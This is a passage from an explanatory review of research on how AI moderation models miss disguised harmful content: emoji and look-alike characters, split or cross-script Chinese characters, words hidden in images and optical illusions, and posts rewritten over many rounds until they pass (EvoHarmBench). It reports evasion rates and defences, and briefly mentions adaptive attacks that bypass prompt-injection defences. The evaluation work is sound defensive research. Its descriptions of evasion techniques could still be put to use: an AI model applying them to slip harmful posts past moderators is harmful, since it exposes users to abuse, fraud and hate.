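The language of the instructions mattered more for disguised text than for plain text. When Yang and colleagues switched GPT-4o from Chinese to English instructions, its miss rate on plain sentences rose only from 19% to 23%, but its evasion rate with emoji doubled from 27% to 54%. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern, with emoji cutting GPT-4o's F1 score by 0.04 under Chinese instructions and 0.14 under English ones. A company that applies one English policy worldwide could easily overlook this weakness if it tests only plain posts.

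More detailed instructions didn't help either. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a longer prompt with examples of plain insults and ordinary complaints, it caught 35% of sentences disguised with visually similar characters, down from 62%.

### Training on disguised text

If models fail because they have seen too little disguised text, training them on more of it should help. Kirk and colleagues asked annotators to write emoji statements that would fool an academic hate-detection model, retrained the model on them, and repeated this twice. For each statement, the annotators also wrote a close variant with the opposite label. The original model was 22 percentage points less accurate on emoji statements than on the versions without emoji. After three rounds and 5,912 examples, the gap was 3 points. Accuracy on harmless statements rose from 80% to 82%. Nearly all the improvement came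 from the first round, which used about 2,000 examples.

Yang and colleagues tried a much smaller version, fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 10 examples. It caught 95% of the emoji sentences instead of 73%, but it also flagged 31% of harmless sentences, up from 3%. Native speakers who checked the results found that it often still misinterpreted the disguised words. The fine-tuning had apparently made it more likely to flag sentences in general without teaching it to decipher those words. Using 40 examples instead of 10 did not reduce the false alarms.

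In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) paired 2,294 toxic Korean sentences with neutral ones and disguised both members of every pair in several ways. One multilingual classifier, trained only on the plain sentences, had an F1 score of 95 out of 100 on plain text and 54 on disguised text. When trained on disguised sentences, it scored 96 on plain text and 90 on disguised text. Two other classifiers also improved on disguised text without getting worse on plain text.

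The balance of the training data probably explains much of this difference. In Lee and colleagues' data, a disguised sentence is as likely to be neutral as toxic, so a model can't use the disguise alone to predict the label. But Lee and colleagues also used thousands of examples, while Yang and colleagues used a few dozen at most, and neither team tested balance and quantity separately. The Korean study also used the same rules to create disguises for training and testing, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a model would handle new disguises.

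*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), a report on a Polish guard model, shows how misleading a test with too little harmless text can be. In one of its benchmarks, 97% of the items count as requests about crime. A classifier that flagged every item as crime and nothing else would score 0.91 out of 1 on a common version of F1. When the developers used this benchmark to set the model's thresholds, the model flagged every safe input as crime.

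The Baszta developers had trained their model on text with typing errors, digits in place of letters and look-alike characters. Cleaning the input before classification still raised the score on altered text by 6.9 percentage points and removed about two thirds of the verdict changes that the alterations had caused. The clean-up methods described earlier are evidently still useful for a model trained on disguised text.

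Prompting can provide some of the benefit without training. Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to look for signs of possible abuse, restore the original wording, and then judge the restored sentence. With this prompt, the model caught 94% of the emoji sentences and flagged 3.2% of harmless ones, a far better balance of detection and false alarms than fine-tuning on 10 examples achieved. It also had to write a longer answer for each post. But the harmless sentences appear to have been plain ones, so the test doesn't show how often the model would misjudge a harmless joke written in emoji.

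### Does it matter which words a writer disguises?

A disguised message may confuse a model because the words that mark it as harmful have changed, or because the text looks strange. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese test designed to separate these explanations. Reviewers labelled each of its 980 items as hostile to a social group, abusive in some other way, benign, or too dependent on context to decide. The first two labels count as harmful.

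Both disguises exploit how Chinese characters are built from parts. The character 加 ("add"), for example, consists of 力 and 口. One disguise writes the two parts as separate characters. The other, cross-script substitution, replaces them with similar symbols from another writing system, such as the Japanese カ and ロ. For each item, the team marked the label-critical words, which are the words a reader needs to judge it, such as an insult and its target. They altered only these words, only the background, or both.

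Two annotators viewed 572 altered forms one at a time and named the original character correctly in 99.13% of their answers. Individual characters therefore remained readable, but the team didn't run the same check on whole messages. Context could make a message easier to read than its separate characters, while a long run of altered characters could make readers give up. In a separate comparison of 200 pairs, annotators preferred the cross-script version in 148 cases and the split version in 20, with no clear preference in the other 32.

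Wang and colleagues tested 12 models from six developers, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They made 176,916 paired evaluations, each comparing one item before and after disguise under the same conditions. They reused the same 980 items with different models, prompts and disguises, and sometimes showed the text as a picture to models that accept images. The team fixed every disguise in advance, so the test doesn't cover users who rewrite a rejected post and try again.

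Overall, the miss rate rose by 6.1 percentage points, the false-alarm rate rose by 4.7, and accuracy in choosing among the four labels fell by 5.0. Because items were repeated, the team estimated uncertainty by resampling whole items, which gave 95% ranges of 4.9 to 7.3 points for misses and 3.4 to 6.1 for false alarms. The size of the effect depended on which words they had altered.

| Words altered | Fall in accuracy | Previously correct decisions that stayed correct |
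|---|---|---|
| Background only | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Label-critical only | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |
| All conditions together | 5.0 points | 75.7% |

Altering the words that determine a text's label lowered accuracy more than altering the background did. The number of altered characters doesn't explain the difference, which only shrank from 2.0 points to 1.8 when the team adjusted for that number. Altering both lowered accuracy the most, and misses rose by 12.5 points.

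Changing background words still raised false alarms by 4.8 points, almost as much as the 5.1 points for label-critical words. People who use unusual characters for fun in words unrelated to harm therefore face a higher risk of having their posts wrongly removed.

Some of the starting texts in SinoGlyphBench were already disguised. They came from the dataset in *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025), whose posts replace words with sound-alikes, initials or digits. Many of those posts are harmless, such as one that writes "I don't understand" with characters that look like a remark about a Miss Li. For texts from this dataset, SinoGlyphBench measures the effect of adding a second disguise, which may understate the total effect.

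### How a quarter of correct decisions can vanish behind a 5-point fall

Accuracy fell by only 5 points, even though 24.3% of correct decisions were lost, because some wrong decisions became right. Wang and colleagues' results by label imply an overall accuracy of 50.3% before disguise and 45.3% after it. For 1,000 evaluations, that works out as follows.

| | Correct after disguise | Wrong after disguise | Total |
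|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before disguise | 381 | 122 | 503 |
| Wrong before disguise | 72 | 425 | 497 |
| Total | 453 | 547 | 1,000 |

The disguised versions turned 122 correct decisions into wrong ones and 72 wrong decisions into correct ones. The net loss is 50, or 5 points of accuracy. The survival rate leaves out the 72 gains:

survival rate = correct both before and after ÷ correct before = 381 ÷ 503 = 75.7%.

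An operator that compared only the two accuracy scores would see 50 changed decisions out of 1,000, although 194 had changed. The 122 lost decisions still matter, because a gain on one post does not help a person threatened in another.

Some of the 122 may have nothing to do with disguise, because a language model can give different verdicts on identical text. Wang and colleagues chose the most repeatable setting wherever a model offered one, but they do not report how often verdicts still changed. They seem to have submitted the original text separately for comparison with each disguise. In one set of 157 items, the percentages for GPT-5.4 mini imply 104 correct decisions on the original text in the first run and 100 in the second, so at least four outcomes must have changed without any disguise. The real number could be higher, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. Running the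 models repeatedly on undisguised text would measure this properly.

Random inconsistency is unlikely to explain the whole result. It should affect both versions about equally, so it wouldn't produce a net rise in misses. It also wouldn't explain why the share of correct decisions that survive the disguise drops from 82% to 68% as more of the message changes. The disguises probably reversed between 10% (the net loss of 50 out of 503) and 24% of correct decisions.

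The labels are a weaker point. Two reviewers labelled every item independently, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.333, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A similar statistic was 0.85 for HatemojiCheck, which has simpler statements and only two labels. Wang and colleagues reviewed the disagreements and settled on final labels, but an initial accuracy of about 50% probably reflects disputed items as well as poor moderation. The strict scoring also lowers accuracy, because a model that calls an abusive post hostile is marked wrong, although a platform would probably remove the post either way.

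Both versions of a message carry the same label, so a wrong label can't by itself make the model's verdicts differ between them. But it can cause a change in verdict to be misclassified. If a joke is wrongly labeled "abusive" and the model stops flagging it after disguise, the test records a miss where a reader might see an improvement. The evidence that disguise changes verdicts is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact split between misses and false alarms.

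### Differences between models and prompts

The averages hide very large differences between models. The next table shows survival rates on the 157 items that Wang and colleagues balanced most carefully. Both label-critical and background words were altered, and the models received a general prompt that didn't mention deliberate disguise. All input was text.

| Model | Split characters | Cross-script characters |
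|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 63% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 52% | 43% |

Each figure rests on roughly 100 decisions, so a difference of a few points means little, but the difference between Gemini and Intern-S1-Pro is far too large to dismiss. One model kept nearly all its correct decisions, which shows that language models can cope with this disguise. Most of the 12 models had more trouble with cross-script characters, the version that annotators had tended to prefer.

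Warning the models about disguise helped only a little on average. Across the 12 models and all three choices of words to alter, a warning in the prompt raised the average survival rate from 83.6% to 84.6% for split characters and from 76.2% to 77.6% for cross-script ones. It helped some models much more, such as GPT-5.5, whose survival rate on fully altered cross-script text rose from 67% to 77%.

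Adding examples of altered characters to the warning worked no better than the warning alone. Wang and colleagues tested this with two Intern models, whose average survival on the same kind of text was 55% with the general prompt, 63% with the warning and 60% with the warning and examples. The experiment was small and covered one family of models, but it gives operators little reason to add such examples to a prompt.

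### Reading, recovering and judging

A moderator can fail on disguised text by misreading the characters, by reading them correctly but missing the intended message, or by understanding the message and still misjudging it. To tell these failures apart, Wang and colleagues required each model to copy out the visible text, write down the message it thought the author intended, explain it briefly and then choose a label. Software compared the copy and the recovered message with the correct versions and recorded the first stage that went wrong. The software accepted near matches, so the results depend on how close a match had to be.

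| First failure | Share of disguised inputs | Range with looser and stricter matching |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 24.8% | 16.7% to 33.8% |
| Recovery | 12.0% | 9.6% to 14.6% |
| Judgement | 32.8% | 26.5% to 38.9% |
| None | 30.4% | 25.1% to 34.8% |

The models passed every stage in 30.4% of answers, but 45.3% of the final labels were correct. In about 15% of cases, a model chose the right label after misreading the text or failing to recover the message. It may have inferred the label from the rest of the sentence, or it may have been lucky. Xiao and colleagues noticed the same thing in 2024, when GPT-4o correctly called some disguised sentences offensive but gave explanations that didn't match their meaning. Labels chosen this way may be less reliable when the surrounding words change.

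Many of the judgement failures would probably have happened without the disguise, because models chose the wrong label for about half of the items even in their plain versions. The matching used to check whether a model recovered the message is also imperfect. In one example that Wang and colleagues classify as a judgement failure, GPT-5.5's recovered message still contains several split characters, including some in a label-critical word. It passed because the sentence as a whole was similar enough to the original.

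An operator can use the same method on its own moderator by asking it for the recovered message along with the verdict. If the model keeps misreading characters, cleaning the text first may help. If it restores an insult correctly but calls it harmless, the operator would need to examine the policy or the model's judgement, because cleaning the text will not fix that error.

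## Tests with harmful text hidden in images

A moderator model processes words in a picture differently from typed words. An image file stores pixels, so it has no code points to normalise and no text to tokenise. A component called a vision encoder divides the picture into small squares and converts them into lists of numbers, which the language model uses along with its instructions. The model can usually copy out the words if those numbers preserve the strokes of the letters, but otherwise it can judge only the rest of the picture.

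A model can therefore miss a hidden message because it doesn't see the letters, or because it reads them but doesn't notice what they spell. For example, if the trees in a picture of a forest spell "hello" when seen from a distance, a model may describe only a forest. If the first letters of a five-line poem spell "hello", a model may copy out the poem correctly and still miss the greeting. A better vision encoder would help with the forest but not with the poem.

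### What SmuggleBench measures

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a test around this distinction in *Making MLLMs Blind*. Their dataset, SmuggleBench, released in April 2026, contains 1,700 images with harmful text disguised in nine ways. They collected 1,100 images from the web and generated the other 600 with software. In 1,400 images, the words are hard for a model to see. In the other 300, the words are legible but buried in other text, made to look like part of an everyday object such as a receipt, or split across a picture puzzle. Three annotators checked every image independently, and the team kept an image only if at least two of them could read the harmful text.

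The researchers told each model to copy out any text in the image and then label the image safe or unsafe. They calculated the evasion rate over all the harmful images. They also measured the text extraction rate, the share of those images for which the model's answer contained every character of the harmful text. A model that labels most of the images safe and extracts little text probably failed to read it, while one that labels them safe despite extracting the text failed to recognize it as harmful.

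The text extraction rate is a rough measure because it compares sets of characters, ignoring order and repetition. If its definition is taken literally, an answer of "hole" would count as a successful reading of "hello", since both words use the letters h, e, l and o. A long English answer could contain all the necessary letters by accident. The measure can also be too strict, because one wrong character makes an otherwise correct reading fail.

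| Disguise | GPT-5: passed | GPT-5: text extracted | Gemini 2.5 Pro: passed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: text extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny text | 98.0% | 18.2% | 80.0% | 40.2% |
| Partly covered text | 98.9% | 9.7% | 82.9% | 22.7% |
| Low contrast | 99.5% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 5.5% |
| Messy handwriting | 95.4% | 15.8% | 60.8% | 44.4% |
| Artistic or distorted lettering | 100.0% | 11.1% | 91.0% | 21.1% |
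| AI-generated illusion | 99.5% | 0.3% | 98.8% | 1.8% |
| Buried in other text | 98.0% | 42.3% | 84.0% | 62.6% |
| Everyday object | 99.0% | 58.0% | 87.0% | 72.0% |
| Picture puzzle | 99.0% | 35.0% | 80.0% | 58.0% |
| Average of the nine | 98.6% | 21.6% | 84.5% | 36.5% |

Four models from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family had evasion rates between 87.7% and 91.9%. Size made little difference. The largest model let through 90.4% of the images, while the smallest, with about 1/29 as many parameters, let through 91.9%.

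Every model failed to read the text in almost all of the illusions, where the arrangement of a scene forms the words. Handwriting was much easier for Gemini, which extracted 44% of the handwritten texts and flagged 39% of the images. With the last three disguises in the table, Gemini often read the text but failed to flag the image. It extracted the text from 64% of these images on average but flagged only 16%, so it must have passed at least 48% after extracting the harmful text.

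### Would the models have caught the same words in plain print?

SmuggleBench did not test the same harmful words in ordinary print, so an evasion rate of 98.6% doesn't show how much the disguise contributed. GPT-5 might have let many of the texts through without it.

GPT-5's results suggest that it passes most harmful images even when it can extract their text. It extracted the text from 21.6% of the images but flagged only 1.4%, so even if it had extracted the text from every image it flagged, it passed more than nine in ten of the images whose text it extracted. The pattern was similar for the six disguises that mainly hide words from view, where it extracted 9.9% and flagged 1.5%. Accidental matches in the extraction measure may explain some of this gap. GPT-5 may also have classified many of the words as acceptable under its instructions, which gave no detailed policy and only told it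 to focus on hate speech, pornography, violence and "malicious redirection".

*When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests models on CamHarmTI, a dataset of more than 4,500 posts, each with one word hidden in a picture. The word completes a sentence printed above or below the picture, and the post is harmful only when the reader finds the word. The researchers also showed models the same text in black on a white background. The table compares this plain version with pictures in which the elements of a scene form the word.

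| Model | Word read, plain | Word read, in a scene | Harm recognised, plain | Harm recognised, in a scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7% | 0.3% | 68.0% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4 | 97.7% | 1.0% | 92.7% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100.0% | 0.6% | 97.5% | 11.3% |

The disguise clearly caused most of these failures. Gemini missed 32% of the harmful posts in plain print and 92% in the disguised version, so the disguise added 60 percentage points. The true miss rate for plain print may be higher, because the researchers first removed posts that were ambiguous or that models inherently misclassified. Words built from recognisable objects, such as seashells on a beach, were a much weaker disguise. Grok 4 read 89% of those and recognised the harm in 81%.

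The plain-print method also works for other kinds of text. Wang and colleagues used matched text and image versions to compare typed Chinese with Chinese shown as a picture. Another solution is to count only images that a moderator flags before anyone alters them. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) did this with three commercial image-moderation services and found that simple edits could reverse some verdicts at all three while leaving the images recognisable. A lack of coverage can't explain those reversals, because each service had flagged the original image.

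CamHarmTI also tested human readers more thoroughly than SmuggleBench did. Four people who knew that the pictures contained words read 96% to 98% of them. Another 114 people judged six posts each without being told about hidden words, and 64% to 89% of their answers correctly identified a post as harmful, depending on the disguise and the type of screen. Nearly everyone who has been told what to look for can probably understand the message. People who have not been told may miss it, which limits the immediate harm but also makes reports of the post less likely.

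### Hateful optical illusions

In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined illusions in more detail. They combined 62 hateful messages (23 text and 39 symbols) with 30 ordinary scenes to generate 1,860 images. Three annotators judged that 1,571 of these displayed the complete message. They noticed it immediately in 1,031 images and needed help, such as a blurred or smaller copy of the image, in the other 540.

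The best of the six image classifiers, an open-source model called Q16, flagged 21% of the images with hidden text and 25% of those with hidden symbols, compared with 70% and 85% of the same messages in plain form. None of the nine vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, scored above 10%. Google's Gemini 2 recognised 87% of the text messages and 90% of the symbols in plain form, but no more than about 4% of either when they were hidden.

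GPT-4o caught every plain message, but only because Qu and colleagues had used GPT-4o to choose the messages, discarding any candidates it didn't consider hateful. OpenAI's moderation service flagged just 1 of the 23 plain text messages and 1 of the 39 plain symbols, so disguising them could hardly lower its detection rate further. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* lists the harassment categories as accepting text only, and Alecci and colleagues note that the same restriction applies to hate. An operator that sends images to such a service without checking which categories support them could mistake the absence of a flag for evidence that an image is harmless.

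Qu and colleagues replaced the hateful messages with single digits to find out whether the models were failing to see the messages or failing to judge them. Even the best model named the digit in fewer than 10% of 260 such images. Recognising a digit doesn't require understanding hate, so the main problem was evidently in seeing. The team then examined CLIP, a vision encoder that many of the open models share. It produced similar numbers for pictures of the same scene regardless of the hidden message. In effect, the information it passed to the rest of the model described the scene and contained little about the message.

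### Do newer models do better?

Newer models have since replaced all those in the main SmuggleBench results. Li, Ma and colleagues also tested a tenth of the images on more than two dozen models, including several newer ones that have themselves since been superseded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest evasion rate, 82.4%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 83.2%. These figures are less precise than the main results. Some disguises appear to have had only seven images in the smaller set, so one changed verdict could move a model's overall average by 1.6 points.

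A more recent study, *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026), tested reading rather than moderation. The researchers created 300 images that each contain two harmless phrases in the same place, one drawn in thin outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people read 99.7% of the outlined phrases and 96.3% of the shaded ones. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and two versions of GPT-5.6, read most of the outlined phrases but at most 1% of the shaded ones, even when the researchers told them there were two phrases and how to separate them.

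The detailed instructions sometimes made the models produce a second phrase anyway, usually one unrelated to the real text. A moderation model prompted to search every picture for a hidden message may likewise invent one and flag a harmless post.

When the researchers shrank the same pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the models read between 94% and 100% of the shaded phrases. The shading was legible to them all along, but the sharper text seems to have distracted them from it. The test uses one style of lettering and no harmful content, so it doesn't measure how often harmful text would evade moderation. It does show that models released well after GPT-5 still had trouble seeing words in pictures.

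### Asking the model to look more carefully

Li, Ma and colleagues first tried to improve moderation by telling the largest Qwen3-VL model to describe anything visually strange, transcribe all the text and consider hidden meanings before giving a verdict. The evasion rate fell from 90.4% to 83.2%. Text extraction rose only from 31.1% to 32.8%, and the model still let through 99% of the illusions. Picture puzzles improved the most, with evasion falling from 91% to 76%, which makes sense because the longer prompt helps the model interpret an image more than it helps it see what is there.

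The tests also included 1,700 harmless pictures from the web. The longer prompt raised the false-alarm rate on these from 1.5% to 4.2%, or from about 26 pictures to 71. It also produces longer answers, which take more computing time. Applying it to every upload on a platform where most content is harmless would add many false alarms and much computing time for a modest gain on disguised images.

Worked examples didn't help either. Li, Zhou and colleagues put three in the prompt of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and it still read fewer than 1% of the words formed by scenes. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on 112 illusions containing hidden text or objects, and the models failed even when the prompt told them to zoom in or adjust the contrast. Such instructions don't by themselves change the image the encoder has already processed.

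### What fine-tuning taught the model

Fine-tuning produced much better results. Li, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller and older model, on half of the SmuggleBench images and half of the harmless ones, then tested it on the rest. Its evasion rate fell from 95.0% to 13.5%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 1.6% to 8.2% (from about 14 to 70 of the 850 harmless test images).

The text extraction rate rose only from 24.8% to 34.9%. After training, the model flagged 86.5% of the harmful images, so even if it flagged every image whose text it extracted, the share it flagged without extracting the text was at least

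86.5% − 34.9% = 51.6%.

It flagged more than half of all the harmful images without transcribing the words that made them harmful. The gap between flagging and transcription was widest for the illusions, where it flagged 84.6% of the images but extracted the text from only 9.0%.

Li, Ma and colleagues suspect that the model had mainly learned the style of the test images. In the training set, every image with disguised text was harmful and the harmless images were ordinary web pictures, so a model could get most answers right by flagging anything that looked like disguised text, without learning what the text meant. Similarly, after Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a few disguised Chinese sentences, it flagged more text but often still misinterpreted it.

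Some of the gap may have less damaging explanations, but occasional missing characters would hardly account for a difference of 76 points on the illusions. The model might have recognised most of a threat but copied one character wrongly, which counts as a failed extraction. The team also limited training images to 262,144 pixels, equivalent to a square of 512 by 512, which could have erased some small lettering.

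A better test would include harmless images in the same styles, such as a birthday greeting in messy handwriting or a shop's name in distorted lettering. If the model had learned only the style, it would flag many of these too. Its false-alarm rate on such images could then be far above 8.2%, which would soon become a problem on a platform used by artists or calligraphers.

Li, Zhou and colleagues had more success when they trained only the vision encoder of the same Qwen model and left its language model unchanged. The share of scene-formed words that the model read rose from 0.5% to 89%, and the share of posts in which it recognised the harm rose from 31% to 88%. The two final figures nearly match, so the model was probably flagging posts because it could read the hidden words. However, the training and test pictures came from the same generation process, and the researchers don't report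 how often the model wrongly flagged harmless posts with hidden words. The result is good evidence that training can teach a model to read words hidden in this way, but weaker evidence that the same training would help with a new disguise.

### Changing the picture before the model receives it

An operator can also blur the image before the model checks it, which removes fine detail and leaves the larger shapes. When Qu and colleagues blurred the illusions and then increased their contrast, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70%, and Q16's from 21% to 82%. They don't report how many harmless illusions the models flagged after the same processing.

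In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) measured both missed hateful images and false alarms on this dataset, using the hidden digits as harmless look-alikes. They scored methods by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful images caught and the share of harmless ones passed. Guessing would score 50%. Simple rules based on a single filter reached only about 60%, partly because they increased false alarms as well as detection.

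Their own system makes seven versions of each picture, including blurred, high-contrast and outlined ones, and compares them with matching versions of known slurs and symbols. It learns which versions to rely on for each image. Its balanced accuracy was 93.2%. It wrongly flagged 9.4% of the illusions that hid harmless digits, though illusions are presumably a tiny part of what most platforms receive. Its larger limitation is that it needs a library of known messages, so it suits a platform looking for a fixed set of extremist symbols better than one looking for any possible threat. Its performance also dropped on families of symbols that weren't in its training data.

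Shrinking the picture is cheaper, but the results depend on the model. According to Chen and Soydaner, SemVink got near-perfect results with it on some large models. When Chen and Soydaner tried it on a 2-billion-parameter model, the share of hidden text and objects the model identified fell from 17% to 3%. Shrinking can also destroy ordinary text, as it did with the outlined phrases in İncidelen and colleagues' test. An operator would therefore have to pay to check both the original picture and the smaller copy.

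## Tests in which rejected content is rewritten and resubmitted

A test with fixed disguises gives each harmful post one chance to get through. On a platform, a writer whose post is rejected can change it and resubmit it, and each verdict shows whether the change worked. A moderator can therefore do well on a fixed test and still eventually accept harmful posts from most writers who keep revising.

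Suppose a moderator catches 80% of disguised posts, and each new version of a post has the same independent chance of passing. The probability that at least one of k versions passes is

1 − 0.8ᵏ,

which is 20% for one version, 67% for five and 93% for twelve. Real attempts aren't independent. A moderator that has understood a message once may well understand the next version, which lowers the probability, while a writer who learns from each rejection raises it. In an adaptive test, people or software rewrite rejected content in the light of the verdict, so researchers can measure the outcome instead of guessing.

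Adaptive tests have already found much higher attack success rates than other tests in a neighbouring field, the protection of chatbots and AI agents against prompt attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts. For most of the 12, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller difference. Against a 4-billion-parameter model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

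### How often people try again

OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for news sites, tested a feature in 2020 that warned people when a comment seemed to break the rules and let them edit it. Simon's *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions* reports that 34% of those warned edited the comment, 36% posted it unchanged and 12% gave up. The other 18% tested the feature by posting again, for example after refreshing the page. About half of the edited comments avoided automatic rejection. Some people had removed the insult, and others had disguised it. Lang's *Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to “Nudges”* reports similar figures for 1.9 million warned comments in January 2021, though more people gave up (21%).

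Most revisions may well be harmless. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 219,052 Twitter users, in which people revised 22% of the replies that triggered a warning and cancelled 9%. The group that received warnings posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group. The University of Florida describes a study in which Reddit users broke fewer rules after a removal, especially if they received an explanation. An explanation would also help someone trying to evade the moderator, but withholding it would lose some of the benefit.

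Adaptive tests estimate how successful a person would be at getting a harmful post through by repeatedly rewriting it, but none of these studies counts the people who do this. Someone selling illegal goods presumably has more reason to persist than an angry commenter does.

### How EvoHarmBench works

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) is an adaptive test for moderator models. It starts from 5,002 Chinese texts that people had posted on shopping, social media and local-service platforms. The platforms' moderation had missed these texts, and users later reported them. They fall into five kinds of violation, with about 1,000 texts each: advertising that draws customers off the platform, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam.

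The team divided the texts into 229 groups, each containing texts with similar meanings and disguises. The test is to find one rewriting strategy that works across a whole group, because a reusable strategy is a bigger problem for a platform than a single post that gets through by chance.

In each of 12 rounds, a language model rewrites all the texts in a group according to the current strategy. The moderator under test judges the results and gives a short reason for each verdict. A comparison model then rates how much of the harmful meaning remains, on a scale from 1 to 5. A revision model uses the verdicts, reasons and ratings to propose a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it scores higher. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did the rewriting, comparing and revising.

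A strategy's score is the average, over all texts in the group, of

b × c, where c = (rating − 1) ÷ 4.

Here b is 1 if the moderator passes the rewrite and 0 if it blocks it. A rewrite that passes with a rating of 4 scores 0.75. A rewrite scores 0 if its rating is 1 or if the moderator blocks it, however clear it is. Jian and colleagues use a simpler rule for the published evasion rates, counting a rewrite as a success if it passes with a rating of at least 3. The denominator is all the texts, including those whose rewrites failed.

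The rewrite must keep the original meaning, because otherwise the rewriting model could succeed by turning a threat into something harmless. Human writers face the same constraint. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes it as a trade-off in which heavier disguise is better at avoiding detection but fewer people can understand the message.

The basic idea predates EvoHarmBench. *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (2024) and *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (2025) had language models play users who reword their messages to get past a supervising model. Their main aim was to study how coded language develops. EvoHarmBench starts from real evasions and compares commercial models.

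### What happened over twelve rounds

Jian and colleagues first submitted the original texts to seven leading models, then ran the rewriting process against each model separately. Newer versions have since replaced several of these models.

| Moderator | Missed, original texts | Missed, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
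| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Evasion rose quickly in the first few rounds of rewriting and then levelled off, so a writer could gain a lot from only a few attempts. Abuse was the hardest content to get through, with an average evasion rate of 62.5%, compared with 89.8% for gambling and fraud and 91.7% for pornography. The differences could be larger within a single model. GPT-5.5 let through 46.8% of rewritten abuse and 97.7% of rewritten gambling and fraud.

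A fixed test can badly overstate how well moderators catch harmful content. In one group of texts promoting gambling platforms, the moderators caught every original, which would be a perfect score on a fixed test, but let through 86% of the rewrites. This group was one of the ten most vulnerable, so it isn't typical, but the average evasion rate exceeded 80% in 139 of the 229 groups.

### What the 80% figure depends on

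The evasion rate of 80.3% was measured on hard cases. Each text had already got past a platform's moderation, and the team kept only those that showed signs of deliberate disguise. A random sample of harmful posts would include many plain ones that leading models catch easily, so the rate can't be assumed to hold for harmful posts in general.

For the same reason, the 38.4% is not a miss rate for plain text. Experts wrote out the plain meaning of every text, but the team reports no results for those versions. The 42-point rise measures only the effect of further rewriting text that a person had already disguised.

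The moderators' instructions also matter. Each of the five prompts, one for each kind of violation, told the model to pass content when the evidence was insufficient. Jian and colleagues point out that the prompts were the same before and after rewriting, so lenient instructions alone can't explain the increase, but the instruction may have more effect after rewriting, when the evidence is less clear. Some moderators may have detected signs of the hidden meaning and still passed the text because of this instruction. A stricter prompt would probably lower the evasion rate and raise the false-alarm rate.

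GPT-5.5 missed fewer of the original texts than GLM 5.1 did. EvoHarmBench doesn't measure false alarms, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.5 interpreted more of the texts correctly or flagged text more readily.

The model that revised the strategy had an advantage over ordinary users because it received the moderator's reason for each verdict. A platform may tell a user only that it has removed the post. The team also chose the best strategy for each group using the same texts on which it reported the results, so a strategy tuned to about 22 texts might work less well on new ones.

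### The same moderator against three rewriters

In an experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the only target, Jian and colleagues replaced the DeepSeek model with two others in turn. The results are the strongest evidence that the 80% figure is not a fixed property of the moderators.

| Model running the rewriting process | Evasion rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
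| GPT-5.5 | 12.3% |

Gemini had missed 37.1% of the original texts, so Qwen's rewrites evaded it only slightly more often than the originals did. GPT-5.5's rewrites succeeded for just 12.3% of requests, more because GPT-5.5 didn't cooperate than because Gemini caught them. For 79.5% of requests, GPT-5.5 refused, returned a warning or wrote a version that complied with the rules. It succeeded on about 60% of the rest, though those requests may have been easier.

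An operator that tested its moderator with a cautious rewriting model could easily conclude, wrongly, that the moderator was robust. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) encountered a milder form of this problem in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*. Their rewriting models often replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms that were too far from the original to be useful.

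The new models also judged whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, so the three figures come from different judges as well as different rewriters. A stricter judge would lower the evasion rate even if the rewrites were equally good. Jian and colleagues did not test the two roles separately.

### Do people still recognise the harm?

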